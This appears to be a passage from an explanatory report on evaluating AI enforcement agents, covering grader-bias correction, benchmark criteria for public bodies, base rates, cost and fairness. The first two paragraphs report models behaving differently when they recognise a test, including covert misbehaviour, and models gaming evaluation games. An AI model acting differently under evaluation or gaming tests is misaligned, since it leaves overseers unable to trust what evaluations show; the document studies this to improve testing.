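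Recognising a test can change how a model behaves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert misbehaviour, while adding reasoning about being tested reduced it. An enforcer that suspects a test might follow the rule more strictly than it would in real use, or it might be more careful about the innocent, and it is hard to predict which. The researcher can at least measure how well the model recognises the refund test by mixing transcripts of it with real refund conversations and asking the model to sort them. The real conversations should come from the same model, because Li and colleagues found that how test-like a transcript seems depends partly on which model wrote it.

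Chen and colleagues suggest changing the payoffs, wording and setting so often that a model can't just recognise a familiar game and play it fairly. They add that playing fairly regardless of the payoffs would itself reveal an attempt to game the test. However, GPT-4o already ignored payoffs in their ordinary games, so such play could be a reason to test a model further but wouldn't prove that it was gaming the test.

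### When another model does the grading

Researchers often use a model to grade transcripts, and its mistakes can distort the sanction rate. Suppose a grader recognises 90 percent of proper sanctions and correctly rejects 70 percent of cases without one. If the agent's true sanction rate is 0.36, the grader will report

0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.516,

so a lenient agent appears to sanction more than half of violators. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the reported rate p with

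(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the share of proper sanctions that the grader recognises and q₀ is the share of other cases that it correctly rejects. Here this gives 0.216/0.6, or 0.36 again.

People also have to label some of the transcripts to estimate q₀ and q₁. With 200 labelled transcripts, half of each kind, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95 percent confidence interval about 20 percentage points wide in this example, however many transcripts the model grades. Reading sanctions directly from the shop's records would avoid most of this work.

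The correction can fail when researchers compare two agents. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a grader can be much more reliable for one model's answers than for another's. On a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect grading, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when it graded biology answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 when it graded those by Gemma 3 12B. Using the same correction for both models can reverse their ranking.

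This could easily happen with enforcers that write differently. Suppose the agent above has a rival with a true sanction rate of 0.32, and the grader mistakes 40 percent of the rival's polite warnings for sanctions. The grader would report a rate of 0.56 for the rival. Applying the original agent's correction would lower this only to 0.43, so the rival would appear stricter than the original agent when it is actually more lenient. Researchers therefore need human labels for each agent they compare.

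Graders can miss violations that are described in euphemisms. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with human labels in only 77.1 percent of 35 decisions about such cases, and it tended to miss violations. If a grader like this also decided which cases were violations, the violations it missed would be left out of the enforcer's sanction rate. The enforcer would probably miss many of the same cases, so its sanction rate would look higher than it was.

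### Tests for public bodies

Rystrøm and colleagues propose that a benchmark for public-sector agents should consist of meaningful tasks that depend on each other as they do in a real process. The tasks should be realistic, representative, and either found in public bodies or subject to the same requirements. The results should cover cost and fairness as well as performance.

Most existing benchmarks don't meet the last two requirements. Of 518 benchmarks for agents, 20.7 percent reported cost, 1.9 percent reported fairness, and one reported both. Only eight combined realistic tasks, a connected process and relevance to the public sector.

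A language model produced these counts by labelling the papers, so they have the same weakness as other model-graded results. Rystrøm and colleagues argue that their conclusion is safe because the model generally judged criteria to be met more often than human labellers did. That was true for realism and connected processes, but in the sample labelled by both, the model found public-sector relevance in 15.2 percent of papers and people found it in 23.5 percent. There may therefore be more than eight such benchmarks. The conclusion that none meets every criterion is more secure, because so few report both cost and fairness.

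The refund test would need several changes to meet these criteria. A benefits office, for example, might test an agent that looks for overpayments. The agent would notice a mismatch in someone's records, ask for an explanation, decide whether the person broke a rule, calculate the repayment and any penalty, send a notice with reasons, and handle an appeal. The test should run these steps together as well as separately, because an agent that enters the wrong income at the start can follow the rules at every later step and still punish an innocent person.

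A representative test also needs a realistic share of violations. Researchers often make half of the cases violations because this gives precise estimates with fewer cases, but in a benefits office the share may be far lower. They can measure both error rates on the balanced set and calculate the expected number of errors at the real share. They should also check the result in a smaller trial with realistic proportions, since an agent that sees one violation after another may become more suspicious.

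The cost of using an agent should include paying the people who correct its mistakes as well as running the model. If every false sanction led to an appeal that took an official half an hour, agent A's nine false sanctions would require 4.5 hours of work and agent B's 180 would require 90.

Agent A could still be treating one group unfairly, even with a false sanction rate of 1 percent. Suppose 90 of the 900 innocent people write in a second language, and all nine false sanctions fall on them. Their false sanction rate is 10 percent, while everyone else's is zero. The test would need more cases from that group to estimate its rate precisely, because nine errors are too few. But an office that saw only the overall figure would not know to investigate.
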